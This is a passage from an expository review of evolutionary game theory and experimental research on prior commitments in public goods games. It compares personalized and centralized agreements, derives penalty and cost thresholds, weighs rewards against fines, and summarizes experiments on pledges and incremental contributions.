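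Han and colleagues made a similar comparison in groups of five. Proposers who insisted on unanimity were more common than peer punishers under most combinations of cost and penalty, even though the proposers faced four rival strategies while the punishers faced only two.

The group comparison is also unfair to punishment because proposers could refuse to play with people who would not commit, while punishers had to play with everyone. In Hauert and colleagues' model, described in the previous section, the option to stay out allowed punishers to prevail. Some of the apparent advantage of commitments may therefore come from the right to refuse. Separating the effect of commitments from the effect of refusal would require giving punishers the same right.

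Free-riders could not punish contributors in either comparison. *Emergence of Social Punishment and Cooperation through Prior Commitments* (Han, 2016) added this possibility to the two-player game. With punishment but no commitments, free-riders dominated the population 99% of the time, and for about half of that time they were free-riders who also punished cooperators. With commitments but no punishment, proposers dominated 53% of the time. When both were available, cooperators who punish free-riders dominated 66% of the time, and overall cooperation was higher than with commitments alone.

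Commitments help these punishers become established. Proposers can displace free-riders who punish cooperators, because proposers refuse to play with anyone who rejects the agreement and collect penalties from anyone who breaks it. The cooperative punishers then displace the proposers, much as unconditional contributors did before, by accepting agreements without paying to arrange them. But free-riders find it harder to exploit these punishers than unconditional contributors, so cooperation is less likely to collapse once the proposals stop.

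The percentages come from a single example, and the payoffs listed for it do not form a prisoner's dilemma. They give a player who cooperates with a defector more than each player gets when both defect, which may be a misprint. The order of events is more useful, because it suggests that a group with a lot of antisocial punishment could start with agreements and introduce punishment later, once most members cooperate. Han and Lenaerts, in *The efficient interaction of costly punishment and commitment*, also treat the two as complementary, and their model combines them in one strategy to deal better with commitment free-riders and people who refuse to commit.

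### Making the penalty enforceable

Members may arrange these agreements themselves, but the models rely on someone being able to make them pay compensation, and Han and colleagues state explicitly that they assume an institution does this. If members have to fund the enforcement, its cost is part of the arrangement cost, and the limits above suggest that this leaves little room for expensive enforcement. Agreements are most promising where enforcement already exists, as with ordinary contracts, or where members can pay a deposit before they play.

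Reputation may be able to replace the fine. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2023) models people who observe games between others and think badly of a player who defects only if the players had committed to cooperate. Observers can then use the agreement to decide which behaviour to judge, which may explain why people make some commitments, such as wedding vows, in public. A group that relies on reputation needs a visible record of both who committed and who contributed.

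People in real groups also differ in how much they want to cooperate. *Commitment & cooperation in social dilemmas with diverse individual preferences* simulated these differences in a two-player setting. Commitments raised cooperation, mainly by keeping people inclined to cooperate from turning uncooperative, but the gain was smaller than in models without these differences. Low arrangement costs and larger penalties still helped, but the population took a long time to settle. A designer testing an agreement should therefore allow enough rounds to see whether members keep proposing it, because a fall in proposals is the earliest sign that the cycle back to free-riding has begun.

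## Handing the commitments to a central party

Proposers are at a disadvantage in personalized schemes because they alone pay to arrange an agreement that benefits everyone. Han and colleagues modelled an alternative in which a third party invites every group member to commit and splits the arrangement cost among those who accept. Their examples of such a party are governments that organize public transport, the United Nations when it supports international agreements, and crowdsourcing platforms. They compared this scheme with personalized commitments using only evolutionary models.

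### How a round works

1. The central party asks each of the N members to commit to contributing.
2. Each member accepts or refuses.
3. If at least F members accept, the agreement takes effect and they split the arrangement cost, ε, equally. If fewer accept, nobody pays anything and the group plays the ordinary game.
4. Members contribute or keep their money. Anyone who accepted an agreement that took effect and then contributed nothing pays the penalty, δ, which does not go to the other members.

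Refusing is free, and members who refuse still draw a full share of the pool.

A strategy specifies whether to accept the agreement, whether to contribute if it takes effect, and whether to contribute if it does not. These three decisions give eight combinations, of which Han and colleagues keep five. The table shows what a fifth member earns in a group with four committed contributors when the multiplier is 3, the contribution is 1 unit, the arrangement cost is 0.5 and the penalty is 4.

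| Fifth member | Accepts? | Contributes under an agreement? | Contributes without one? | Earns if F = 4 | Earns if F = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed contributor | Yes | Yes | No | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Fake committer | Yes | No | No | −1.70 | −1.70 |
| Commitment free-rider | No | Yes | No | 2.00 | 0 |
| Unconditional free-rider | No | No | No | 2.40 | 0 |
| Contrarian | No | No | Yes | 2.40 | −0.40 |

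In the personalized scheme, commitment free-riders accepted agreements because accepting cost them nothing. With a central party, accepting means paying a share of the fee, so they refuse and contribute anyway. A population of contrarians never forms an agreement and therefore always contributes. Contrarians fill the role that unconditional contributors had in the personalized model.

### How large the penalty must be

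By the shortcut from the first section, committed contributors are risk-dominant over fake committers if they earn at least as much when we add up earnings over all possible groups. Both types accept, so the agreement always takes effect and everyone pays ε/N. In a group with k committed contributors,

- a committed contributor earns rkc/N − c − ε/N
- a fake committer earns rkc/N − ε/N − δ

where c is the contribution. The first line runs from k = 1 to N and the second from k = 0 to N − 1. The fee appears N times in each sum and cancels. The shares of the pool cancel too, except for the rc that each committed contributor receives in a group made up entirely of them. What remains is rc − Nc ≥ −Nδ, or

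δ ≥ (N − r)c / N

With five members, a multiplier of 3 and a contribution of 1, the penalty must be at least 0.4. This equals what a member gains by withholding, so the same penalty works whether members copy high earners or calculate their best choice. Personalized agreements needed a penalty of only 0.30 to win out when members copied high earners, because the proposers collected the penalties. In the four-member game, the minimum penalty is again 12 tokens.

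The minimum penalty is always smaller than the contribution c, so a penalty equal to c is enough. Han and colleagues' example uses a penalty ten times the minimum.

### What the agreement may cost

The other three strategies refuse to commit, so the penalty never applies to them. Only the threshold and the fee determine how well committed contributors do against them. The fee enters each calculation in the same way, because k payers each pay ε/k. Summed over all groups in which the agreement takes effect, these shares come to εS, where S = 1/F + … + 1/N.

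Against unconditional free-riders, nobody earns anything in groups below the threshold. In groups at or above it, both types draw the same share of the pool, and these shares cancel apart from the rc in a group with no free-riders. Committed contributors pay c in each of the N − F + 1 kinds of group that go ahead. They are risk-dominant if

(r + F − N − 1)c ≥ ε × S

Commitment free-riders contribute whenever an agreement takes effect, so they do less damage. The condition for them is (r − 1)c ≥ ε × S, which holds whenever the previous condition does.

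Contrarians reverse the roles when too few members commit. They then contribute, while committed contributors keep their money and share in the pool. Over all groups, the shares of the pool cancel completely. Committed contributors pay c in N − F + 1 kinds of group and contrarians pay it in F kinds, so the condition is

(2F − N − 1)c ≥ ε × S

This can hold with a positive fee only if F is more than half of N + 1. If F is lower, the agreement takes effect more easily, and committed contributors pay more often than contrarians do.

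Combining the conditions gives the limit on the arrangement cost:

ε ≤ c × (min{F, r} + F − N − 1) / (1/F + … + 1/N)

The table below gives the limits for a group of five with a multiplier of 3 and a contribution of 1. The last column gives the corresponding limit for personalized commitments, from Han and colleagues' earlier group model.

| Threshold | Numerator | S | Limit, centralized | Limit, personalized |
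|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Negative | – | None low enough | None low enough |
| 3 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.88 |

The personalized limit covers only the three kinds of free-rider. Unconditional contributors beat proposers at any arrangement cost above zero.

A limit of 10 units equals the group's entire gain from cooperation, so at that limit each member would pay 2 units to arrange an agreement that earns them 2 units. The formula gives the highest cost that members who copy one another will tolerate, and a designer should not read it as a reasonable charge. In the four-member game, where all four must accept, the limit is 48 tokens, which is again the whole gain. The limit for personalized commitments is 5.8 tokens. With 20 members and a multiplier of 3, a central party can tolerate one refusal as long as the agreement costs less than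 9.7 units. If members arrange it themselves, the limit is only 0.56 units.

When the public good is very productive, a central party has to be stricter than proposers. With five members and a multiplier of 4, proposers can go ahead despite two refusals, but a central party can allow only one, because of the contrarians.

### The disagreement at a threshold of three

The limit at F = 3 is zero, so any fee should put committed contributors at a disadvantage against two of their rivals. Yet Han and colleagues report that committed contributors were the most common strategy in their simulations at that value.

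The two results can differ because risk-dominance compares one pair of strategies at a time, while a strategy's share of time depends on every possible takeover. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008), which assumes weak selection, explains that when random switches are rare, the most common strategy is the one that takes over well against all its rivals taken together. At F = 3, committed contributors easily beat fake committers and commitment free-riders. They fall short against each of the other two strategies by only 0.39 units, summed over five kinds of group, so their larger advantages over the first two could in principle outweigh these shortfalls.

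The payoffs printed in the paper reproduce its published result at F = 4. At F = 3, however, the same payoffs lead unconditional free-riders to dominate about two thirds of the time and committed contributors less than a tenth, so a designer should treat F = 3 as too low for this group.

### Centralized and personalized commitments compared

With a threshold of four, an arrangement cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 4, the two schemes compare as follows. Percentages are shares of time.

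| Outcome | Personalized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone proposes (personalized) or commits and contributes (centralized) | 42% | 97% |
| Everyone free-rides in some way | 45% | 3% |
| Everyone contributes unconditionally | 13% | – |
| Average earnings per member | 1.06 | 1.84 |

Members could earn at most 2 units each, so the centralized scheme achieves 92% of the possible gain and the personalized scheme 53%. Requiring all five members to accept raises the share of committed contributors to 100% in the centralized scheme, but proposers do no better when five members must accept than when four must.

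The difference holds across a range of costs and penalties. Han and colleagues found that proposers reached about 80% at best, while committed contributors reached 100% at thresholds of four and five and stayed above 50% at much higher arrangement costs. When selection is stronger, meaning that members copy high earners more reliably, unconditional free-riders take over the personalized scheme, but committed contributors become more dominant in the centralized one.

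The ranking reversed at low thresholds (F = 1 or 2), where the personalized scheme did better. Committed contributors were rare at these thresholds even when the agreement cost little. For example, if two members commit at F = 2 and three unconditional free-riders refuse, each contributor loses 0.05 units and each free-rider gains 1.2.

Proposers who set a low threshold suffer the same loss against unconditional free-riders in both schemes. But in the personalized scheme the other rival types all accept, so the threshold doesn't affect how proposers do against them. In the centralized scheme three of the five strategies refuse, and a low threshold helps all three.

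### Does free-riding on the fee disappear?

Han and colleagues attribute the improvement to the central party, which they say removes the free-riding on arrangement costs that held the personalized scheme back. But the payoffs still leave an incentive to refuse the fee. At F = 4, a member who refuses it but contributes anyway earns 2 units, because the other four are enough for the agreement, while members of a fully committed group earn 1.9. An unconditional free-rider gains even more by refusing.

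Refusing is no longer profitable once too many people do it. If two members of a group of five refuse, the agreement fails and everyone earns nothing. At F = 5, a single refusal has that effect, so a member who refuses in order to save 0.1 units on the fee loses 1.9 units.

In the personalized scheme, a commitment free-rider accepts without paying and still counts towards the threshold, but with a central party only payers count. This rule limits free-riding on the fee, and members could adopt it without a third party by counting only those who pay a share.

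In the two-player game from the previous section, proposers who asked their partner to pay half the cost could sustain an agreement three times as expensive. Han and colleagues did not test a group game in which members arrange the agreement themselves and everyone who accepts shares the cost, so we can't yet tell how much of the improvement from 42% to 97% comes from the central party and how much from sharing the cost.

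A threshold below unanimity also allows some members to refuse permanently. In a large population at F = 4, unconditional free-riders earn more than committed contributors when they are rare and less when they are common. The two types earn the same when about 9% of members free-ride. At that point, roughly 93% of groups still reach the threshold, but average earnings fall to about 1.65. The 97% figure does not reflect this mix because it covers only populations in which everyone has the same strategy.

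People may also react to a fee by leaving others to pay it. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026), members voted on how to divide the return from a public good. Voting raised contributions compared with equal shares, and contributions improved most over time when voting was free. When members had to pay to vote, more of them abstained and relied on others to keep the institution going. That experiment had no participation threshold, which would make abstaining costly in the centralized scheme.

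### A missing strategy

Han and colleagues leave out members who accept the agreement and then contribute whether or not it takes effect. They argue that contributing without an agreement is never the better choice, so such members should lose to committed contributors. But the two types earn the same as long as everyone accepts, because agreements then never fail. Members who contribute regardless can therefore replace committed contributors by chance.

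The group loses its protection when some members contribute even if the agreement fails, because a free-rider who refuses to commit then still shares the proceeds. Adding this strategy to the calculation at F = 4 lowers the committed contributors' share of time from 97% to about 70%. That is still well above 42%, but the strategy brings back a version of the cycle that weakened the personalized scheme.

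*Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) included all eight strategies in a two-player version. Without mistakes, none was fully stable, because each earned the same as another strategy. Committing and contributing could become stable when players sometimes accepted or refused by accident. Accidental refusals make some agreements fail, and members who contribute anyway then earn less than those who hold back. A central party that never lets an agreement fail would remove this useful difference in earnings.

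### Which assumptions favour the central party

The most important assumption is that the central party is honest and costs nothing beyond the arrangement cost. At F = 4, running costs of about 4 units per group and round would reduce members' earnings to what they get from personalized commitments. If members paid those costs through the fee, lower running costs would be enough to cause problems, because the limit of 2.2 leaves only 1.7 units for them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a real institution may also have to recruit members, police them and run courts, which would add to its costs.

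The central party may also want to make money. Han and colleagues see it as an advantage that the scheme needs no outside budget and can even earn the organizer a profit. But with a unanimity rule, members who copy one another would accept almost any fee below their entire gain. At an arrangement cost of 4.7 units, they would earn no more than with personalized commitments at a cost of 0.5. Nearly everyone would still contribute, so contribution figures alone would not reveal the overcharging.

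The central party might also be corrupt. *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (2022) describes an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which leaders with more power to punish could raise contributions when bribery was impossible, but lowered them when it was possible. In the paper's own model, the effect of corruption depends on how ready contributors and free-riders are to pay bribes. A fake committer in the centralized scheme gains 0.4 units by withholding, so it would still profit after paying any smaller bribe to have the penalty waived, however large the penalty was.

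Personalized commitments don't avoid this problem entirely, since they too assume that some institution makes people pay compensation. Both models also assume that everyone can see who contributed. These shared assumptions make commitments in general look better, but they do little to explain why one scheme outperforms the other.

Both models use the same arrangement cost, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Khan (2026), in *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins*, gives reasons to expect a third party to cost less. Legal contracts usually state their terms more precisely than informal promises, and each person's contribution to a shared enforcement body is small compared with the cost of pursuing a breach alone. A tenant and a landlord who have never met can rely on a lease without first checking each other's reputation. However, Khan's argument is philosophical and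 historical, and it sets aside cases in which such institutions harm cooperation. At F = 4, even a central party that cost twice as much as the members' own arrangements would stay within its cost limit whenever those arrangements stayed within theirs.

The fee-sharing rule clearly favours the centralized scheme, but the rule about fines works against it. Proposers receive compensation when somebody breaks a personalized agreement, while committed contributors in the centralized scheme get none. If one member of a group of five breaks the commitment, each of the other four earns 1.3 units in the centralized scheme and 2.28 in the personalized one. Han and colleagues chose this rule for simplicity, but if the central party keeps the fines, it profits when members break their word.

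Counting only uniform populations probably also favours the central party. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, which drops that restriction for two-player games, found that proposers and members who accept without paying can coexist in a stable mix. If mutual cooperation gains each player 1 unit, an agreement costs 0.25, and proposers pay only after the partner has accepted, the paper's formula gives a population with about 86% proposers. About 2% of pairs would then contain no proposer. If something similar happens in larger groups, personalized commitments need not collapse as often as the 45% suggests.

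### Other tests of the threshold

Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, tested thresholds in a different setting, a grid of 10,000 simulated players. Each player played in groups of five with its neighbours and copied only those neighbours. They included all eight strategies and charged no fee for joining.

Without penalties, the threshold made little difference to cooperation, except when it was three. Low thresholds eliminated the players who committed and high thresholds eliminated those who refused, but free-riders survived in both cases. At a threshold of three, committers and refusers coexisted, and players who adjusted their behavior to whether an agreement had formed did better than unconditional free-riders.

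Cooperation was most widespread when the threshold was four or five and the penalty was strong. Under high thresholds, the remaining free-riders were those who committed, so the penalty could apply to them, whereas under low thresholds free-riders avoided the penalty by refusing to commit. Intermediate thresholds could sustain some cooperation with weaker penalties, but not as much.

These results support a high threshold, and they come from a model that includes the members whom the 2017 comparison omitted. They also show that the threshold can't replace the penalty. Because the model has no fee, the results don't show whether members would pay for the agreement.

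In both group models, everyone must play after the agreement takes effect. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) lets players leave after committing and take a fixed payment, worth more than mutual defection but less than mutual cooperation. Players accepted agreements slightly more often, but if the agreement had even a small cost, most of them left and hardly anyone cooperated.

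Nobody penalized or rewarded anyone in that version, so a well-enforced agreement could still work. But the result shows that an agreement should say what happens to members who leave after accepting. If leaving carries no penalty, members can accept for the sake of appearances and then withdraw. When Song and Han added rewards for keeping the agreement, they found that letting members leave without losing the reward can produce higher welfare, though less cooperation, if the outside option is valuable and money for rewards is short.

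### Setting the threshold, the cost and the penalty

Suppose ten households share a facility. Each can contribute 10 units, contributions are multiplied by 4, and a housing association offers to arrange the agreement for 40 units. The association could plan the scheme as follows.

1. Check that the agreement is worth having. Full contribution would gain the group (r − 1) × N × c, or 300 units, compared with no contributions at all. But if the households already contribute 4 units each on average, the agreement can add only 180. The arrangement cost and all running costs together must stay below that figure.

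2. Set the penalty. The minimum is (10 − 4) × 10/10, or 6 units. If the association detects only 80% of breaches, and never accuses anyone wrongly, the minimum rises to 7.5. A penalty of 10, equal to the contribution, leaves a margin for error.

3. Find the thresholds that can support the cost. The formula allows about 30 units at a threshold of eight, 95 at nine and 300 at ten. At seven or below, no positive cost is low enough. An agreement that costs 40 units therefore needs at least nine households.

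4. Choose between the remaining thresholds by estimating how often households will refuse for reasons unrelated to the scheme, such as a missed letter. If each does so 5% of the time, all ten accept in only 60% of cases, but at least nine accept in 91%. A threshold of nine is then more practical, although it allows one household to refuse and still benefit.

5. Collect the fee only after enough households have accepted, or refund it if the agreement fails. In the model, nobody pays for an agreement that does not take effect. In the two-player version of personalized commitments, making proposers pay before they knew the partner's answer allowed universal free-riding to become stable.

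6. Calculate what members keep. If all ten households accept and contribute, each earns 30 units minus a fee of 4. If one refuses and contributes nothing, it earns 36 and the others about 21.6 each. An association that finds this gap too large to defend can insist on unanimity or pay for a cheaper agreement.

The association must also be prepared to let an agreement fail. If it goes ahead with eight households after announcing a threshold of nine, the next group will learn that refusing is safe. Committed members must then withhold their contributions too, because refusers lose out only if contributions stop when the agreement fails. This is hard to enforce among people who want to help regardless, and it is harmful if the group can't go a season without the public good.

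Once the scheme is running, a drop in acceptances gives earlier warning of trouble than a drop in contributions. With a threshold of nine, a fall from ten acceptances to nine changes the pool little, but it means that someone has discovered that one household can refuse and still benefit. The group may be able to tolerate this if different households take turns refusing. But if several refuse in the same round, each expecting the others to contribute, the agreement will fail even though all of them would have gained from it.

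## Spending on participation or on compliance

The central party in the previous section charged members for arranging their agreement. A government or charity may instead have its own money to spend on supporting an agreement. It can reward people for joining, or it can spend the money on compliance, by rewarding members who keep the agreement or fining those who break it. The evidence on this choice comes entirely from evolutionary models. Han studied it in the two-player model with eight strategies mentioned in the previous section, published in its final form in 2022.

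### The two-player model

Two players meet once in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating costs a player 1 unit and gives the partner 2. The institution has a budget of u per player and spends a fraction α of it on participation.

1. A third party invites both players to commit to cooperating.
2. Each accepts or refuses. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and they then pay the arrangement cost.
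3. Each player cooperates or defects.
4. The institution pays αu to each player who was willing to join. It uses the remaining (1 − α)u either to reward each player who kept the agreement or to fine each player who broke it.

The eight strategies combine the same three decisions as the group model in the previous section. With two players, one refusal prevents an agreement, so what a refuser would have done under an agreement makes no difference, and the eight strategies produce only six kinds of behaviour. The most important are committed cooperators (the two-player counterpart of committed contributors), fake committers and unconditional free-riders.

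Han found that, with a large enough budget, rewarding compliance led to more cooperation than fining breaches. Setting aside part of the budget to encourage participation significantly increased cooperation with both rewards and fines. But when this share was too high, fake committers, who commit and then defect, came to dominate the population.

### One budget divided three ways

The payoffs show why both extremes fail. Suppose the budget is 1.5 units per player, the agreement costs each player 0.1, and the institution uses rewards. The table gives the first player's earnings.

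| Player | Partner | All on compliance | 0.3 on joining, 1.2 on compliance | All on joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins and cooperates | Joins and cooperates | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Joins and defects | Joins and cooperates | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Joins and cooperates | Joins and defects | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Joins and defects | Joins and defects | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Willing to join, defects without an agreement | Refuses and defects | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
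| Refuses and defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the institution spends its whole budget on rewarding players for joining the commitment, a player who has joined always earns 1 unit more by defecting. In a population of 100 with β = 0.1, a single fake committer, who joins and then defects, takes over from committed cooperators with a probability of about 10%, and the reverse practically never happens. Everyone then joins to collect the payment and nobody cooperates. The institution spends 1.5 units per player, and each player ends up with 1.4.

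Breaking the agreement saves 1 unit whatever the partner does, so the institution has to spend more than 1 unit on compliance to make keeping the agreement the better choice. With a budget of u units, the share spent on joining must therefore stay below 1 − 1/u. For a budget of 1.5, this limit is a third, or 0.5 units. If the budget is below 1, no division of it can make keeping the agreement the better choice.

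Spending everything on compliance makes it hard for agreements to get started. In a population of refusers, the first player willing to join an agreement finds no partner, so it receives no reward and earns 0 like everyone else. Willingness to join can then spread only by chance until two such players meet. A payment of 0.3 for joining immediately gives the first willing player a higher payoff than the refusers. The next table shows how likely a single committed cooperator is to take over a population of unconditional free-riders, again with 100 players and β = 0.1.

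| Compliance money spent on | All 1.5 on compliance | 0.3 on joining, 1.2 on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| Fines | 2.4% | 4.4% |

### Rewards or fines

A reward of 1.2 for keeping the agreement and a fine of 1.2 for breaking it deter fake committers equally well. Rewards work better against people who refuse to join, because they make membership more attractive, while fines don't apply to them. With 0.3 units spent on joining, two committed cooperators earn 2.4 units each under rewards and 1.2 under fines.

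This difference also matters once everyone has joined. As in the previous section, players who cooperate with or without an agreement can then replace committed cooperators by chance. A free-rider who refuses to join earns 2 units from such a player, which is more than members earn from one another under fines but less than they earn under rewards. The free-rider therefore starts at a disadvantage under rewards.

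Rewards, however, cost most when they succeed, as Han acknowledges. If everyone joins and cooperates, the reward scheme in the example costs 1.5 units per player, more than the 1 unit each gains from cooperation. The version with fines costs only 0.3, because nobody is fined. If members finance the rewards through a tax, the payments cancel out within the group and welfare falls only by the cost of administration. But the tax would have to apply to refusers too, because otherwise players could avoid it by staying out.

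A related problem arises when the budget is fixed. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) point out in *First carrot, then stick* that rewarding many cooperators or punishing many defectors is either very expensive or spreads the money too thinly to work. For games without a prior agreement, they propose rewarding cooperators at first and punishing defectors later.

### When members interact only with neighbours

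Flores and Han's grid of simulated players, described in the previous section, shows how this works in groups. Their institution has a fixed budget for each group of five, which it spends either on rewards shared among the members who kept the agreement or on fines divided among those who broke it. In one example, the multiplier is 3.6 and the budget is 0.19 units per member, or 0.95 per group. A member saves 0.28 units by breaking the agreement.

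If only one member breaks the agreement, that member pays the entire fine of 0.95, which is more than enough to deter. If all five break it, each pays 0.19, which is less than a member would lose by contributing alone. With rewards, a lone contributor among fake committers would collect 0.95, but when all five contribute, each receives 0.19 and could gain by withholding. The same budget can therefore start compliance through rewards or maintain it through fines, though in this example neither method does both.

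In the simulations, rewards produced similar levels of cooperation whatever the participation threshold, because they gave contributors a reason to join. Fines needed a high threshold, as the previous section explained, so rewards did better at low ones. At high thresholds the two performed similarly overall, but fines did clearly better when four of the five members had to commit.

When rewards were small, making the public good more productive sometimes reduced cooperation. With a threshold of two and a budget of 0.1 per member, raising the multiplier above 4 allowed contributors who had not joined to displace those who had. The institution then had nobody to reward, and cooperation fell for a while.

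Weak fines could produce a cycle. Fake committers displaced committed contributors, refusers displaced the fake committers because refusers paid no fines, and committed contributors then displaced the refusers. At a threshold of five, this cycle sustained some cooperation with a multiplier as low as 1.1, where cooperation would normally disappear. Stronger fines eliminated the fake committers, which ended the cycle and left only committed contributors.

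Limiting interactions to neighbours can partly replace spending on compliance, because neighbouring cooperators mostly benefit one another. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, studied unenforced promises between two players. When players could meet anyone, these promises sustained cooperation mainly where payoffs had little influence on whom players copied. The promises worked better when players met only their neighbours. In Flores and Han's groups, however, agreements without rewards or fines made little difference except at a threshold of three, so a designer can't assume that unenforced promises will work as well in groups.

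### When members may leave

In Song and Han's game, players can leave after joining, and if either leaves, both receive a fixed payment between 0 and 1. The institution spends its whole budget on compliance. It rewards only members who cooperate under a strict rule, but under a flexible rule it also rewards those who leave, since they have not defected.

Suppose leaving pays 0.5, the reward is 0.5 and the agreement costs each player 0.1. A member who joins and then leaves earns 0.9 under the flexible rule and 0.4 under the strict one. A member who cooperates earns 1.4 if the partner does too, but loses 0.6 if the partner defects. If the partner stays, cooperating is therefore better than leaving when the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate under the strict rule, or more than 75% likely under the flexible rule.

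The strict rule therefore produced more cooperation. When leaving paid 0.1, the population switched from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating at a reward of about 0.75. This reward is enough to bring about cooperation among players who copy one another, but players who calculate their best choice would still defect because defecting saves them 1 unit.

The flexible rule's welfare advantage was clearest when the budget was 0.5 or less. A reward this small does little to stop defection, and two players who leave are better off than two who defect. A higher arrangement cost shifted the advantage back to the strict rule, because under the flexible rule people pay to set up agreements that they intend to leave.

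Rewards can also attract people to an agreement that costs more than it's worth. If joining costs each player 1.2 units and the institution's reward is 1.5, two cooperators earn 1.3 each, but without the reward they would each lose 0.2. Song and Han found this kind of net loss when arrangement costs were high, even though most players cooperated.

The ability to leave is less helpful here than in Sasaki's model of fines without a prior agreement, where it reduced the fine needed for cooperation. In Sasaki's model, people decided whether to take part before entering the game. Song and Han's players can join, see that an agreement has formed and still cancel the game for both. A designer should therefore distinguish a right to stay out from a right to leave after joining, and be more reluctant to pay people who use the latter.

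### When the problem is coordination

In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) asked the same question about technology firms that, like those in the section on personalized commitments, do best by choosing different technologies. Two firms agree that one will adopt a new technology and the other an old one, and that the first will compensate the second. The researchers compared two sets of payoffs, with the firms splitting an arrangement cost of 1 equally.

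| Outcome | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| One adopts the new technology, the other the old | 5 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Both adopt the new technology | 2 each | 0.5 each |
| Both adopt the old technology | 0 each | 0 each |
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 each | 1 each |

With a budget of 1 unit per firm, coordination in the first game was low however the institution divided its money. With rewards, it fell steadily as more of the budget was spent on getting firms to join. In the second game, rewards kept coordination close to its maximum until more than 90% of the budget was spent on getting firms to join, while fines worked best when about 60% was spent this way.

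The payoffs in the first game suggest that it is less favourable to coordination than the second, although Ogbo and colleagues describe it as more favourable. In the first game, the new technology is each firm's best choice whatever the other firm does, so firms are tempted to free-ride and also need to coordinate. A firm that adopts the new technology and refuses to pay compensation earns 4.5 instead of 2.5. By the shortcut from the first section, firms that keep the agreement are risk-dominant over those that break it in this way only if spending on compliance exceeds 1.5 units, which is more than the entire budget. In the second game, any positive amount is enough, which leaves most of the budget for attracting members.

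Ogbo and colleagues conclude that rewards consistently do better than fines, but their results are more mixed across different budgets and ways of dividing them. In the first game, fines usually did slightly better, by up to about 7.5 percentage points. In the second, rewards did better by as much as 31 points, but fines did better by 11 when the budget was about 0.9 and 60% of it was spent on participation. A designer should therefore work out how much a member gains by breaking the agreement before deciding that rewards are generally better.

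### From pairs to groups

Flores and Han's simulations of groups support one of Han's findings, that rewards can bring in people whom fines can't reach. They don't test how to divide spending between participation and compliance, because their institution never pays people for joining. Nobody has shown that the best division for pairs is also best for groups, and the results on leaving and on dividing a budget between coordinating firms also come only from pairs.

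Groups may well need to spend more on participation than pairs do. In a pair, a refuser always prevents the agreement and so can't benefit from it. In the previous section's group of five with a threshold of four, a free-rider who refused while the others committed earned 2.4 units, compared with 1.9 for joining and contributing. Closing that gap would take a payment of more than 0.5 units per member, or more than 2.5 for the group. Requiring all five to join would remove the gap without any payment.

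However, a high threshold makes it harder for an agreement to form. A member of this group needs three or four willing partners, compared with one in a pair, and the institution can't spend its money for compliance until they join. Payments for joining might help, but if the institution makes them even when the agreement fails, people can collect them without contributing.

A designer with several groups could first set aside enough money to make complying better for members than breaking the agreement, and then vary the payment for joining across groups. If few members join, the payment is probably too small. If many join but few contribute, more of the money should go to compliance.

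## Testing commitment schemes on people

The case for commitments in the last three sections came from evolutionary models. Researchers have also paid people to play public goods games in which they can make promises, hand over deposits or bind themselves in advance. These experiments differ mainly in how hard it is to go back on an agreement. In the loosest ones a player can ignore the agreement, while in the strictest the computer makes the contribution for them.

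### Promises and pledges

In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner challenged the assumption that people can't make credible commitments unless an outsider enforces them. They compared agreements with and without sanctions in an experiment on a common-pool resource, where whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023), Duell, Mengel and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that punishment works best when people can talk beforehand and settle on a norm. The experiment is indirect evidence for public goods games, because participants were tempted to take too much rather than give too little.

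Chen and Komorita (1994) varied how binding a pledge was in a public goods game. According to the summary in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001), people contributed 36% of their endowment when a pledge bound only the person who made it, and up to 73% when it bound everyone in the group to the same amount. Han and colleagues add that pledges nobody enforced led to low contributions.

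The 36% is no better than the average of 38% in Zelmer's meta-analysis of games without any scheme, though baselines vary too much for a close comparison. A pledge that binds only one person achieves so little because the pledger loses by making it. In the four-member game from the first section, where each token in the pool returns 0.4 to every member, the pledger loses 0.6 of a token for every token promised. If the pledge binds all four, one promised token puts four in the pool and the pledger gets 1.6 back. Even a selfish member should then pledge everything, so 73% is still less than self-interest alone would produce.

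### Contributing in small steps

Members can also limit their risk by contributing a little at a time and waiting for others to match them. Kurzban and colleagues took this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined two donors each willing to give a large sum only if the other did too.

One experiment tested a commitment scheme on groups of five people over ten rounds. Each player had 50 tokens per round, and every token in the pool returned a third of a token to each member. A round lasted 90 seconds, during which players could add tokens one at a time and watch the others' contributions change. In half the groups, players could also take tokens back. Contributions fell from round to round in those groups but held roughly steady in the groups where players could only add. The difference in average contributions was not statistically significant, with five groups of each kind.

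In a second experiment with 100 people, players saw only the highest or only the lowest current contribution in their group. Contributions rose over time in only one of the four conditions, the one where players saw the lowest contribution and nobody could withdraw tokens. By the end, three of its five groups were contributing more than 75% of their tokens. Members stayed about one token above the lowest contributor, who then had a reason to add another. At 75%, members earn an average of 75 tokens, compared with 50 if nobody contributes and 83 if everyone contributes fully.

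The other two groups ended below 10%. In one of them, a player contributed nothing in seven of the ten rounds. A player in one of these two groups said afterwards that they were following the dominant strategy. When everyone matches the lowest contribution, a single member can keep the group at zero. The player probably lost money this way, since the others seemed ready to match any increase.

### Deposits

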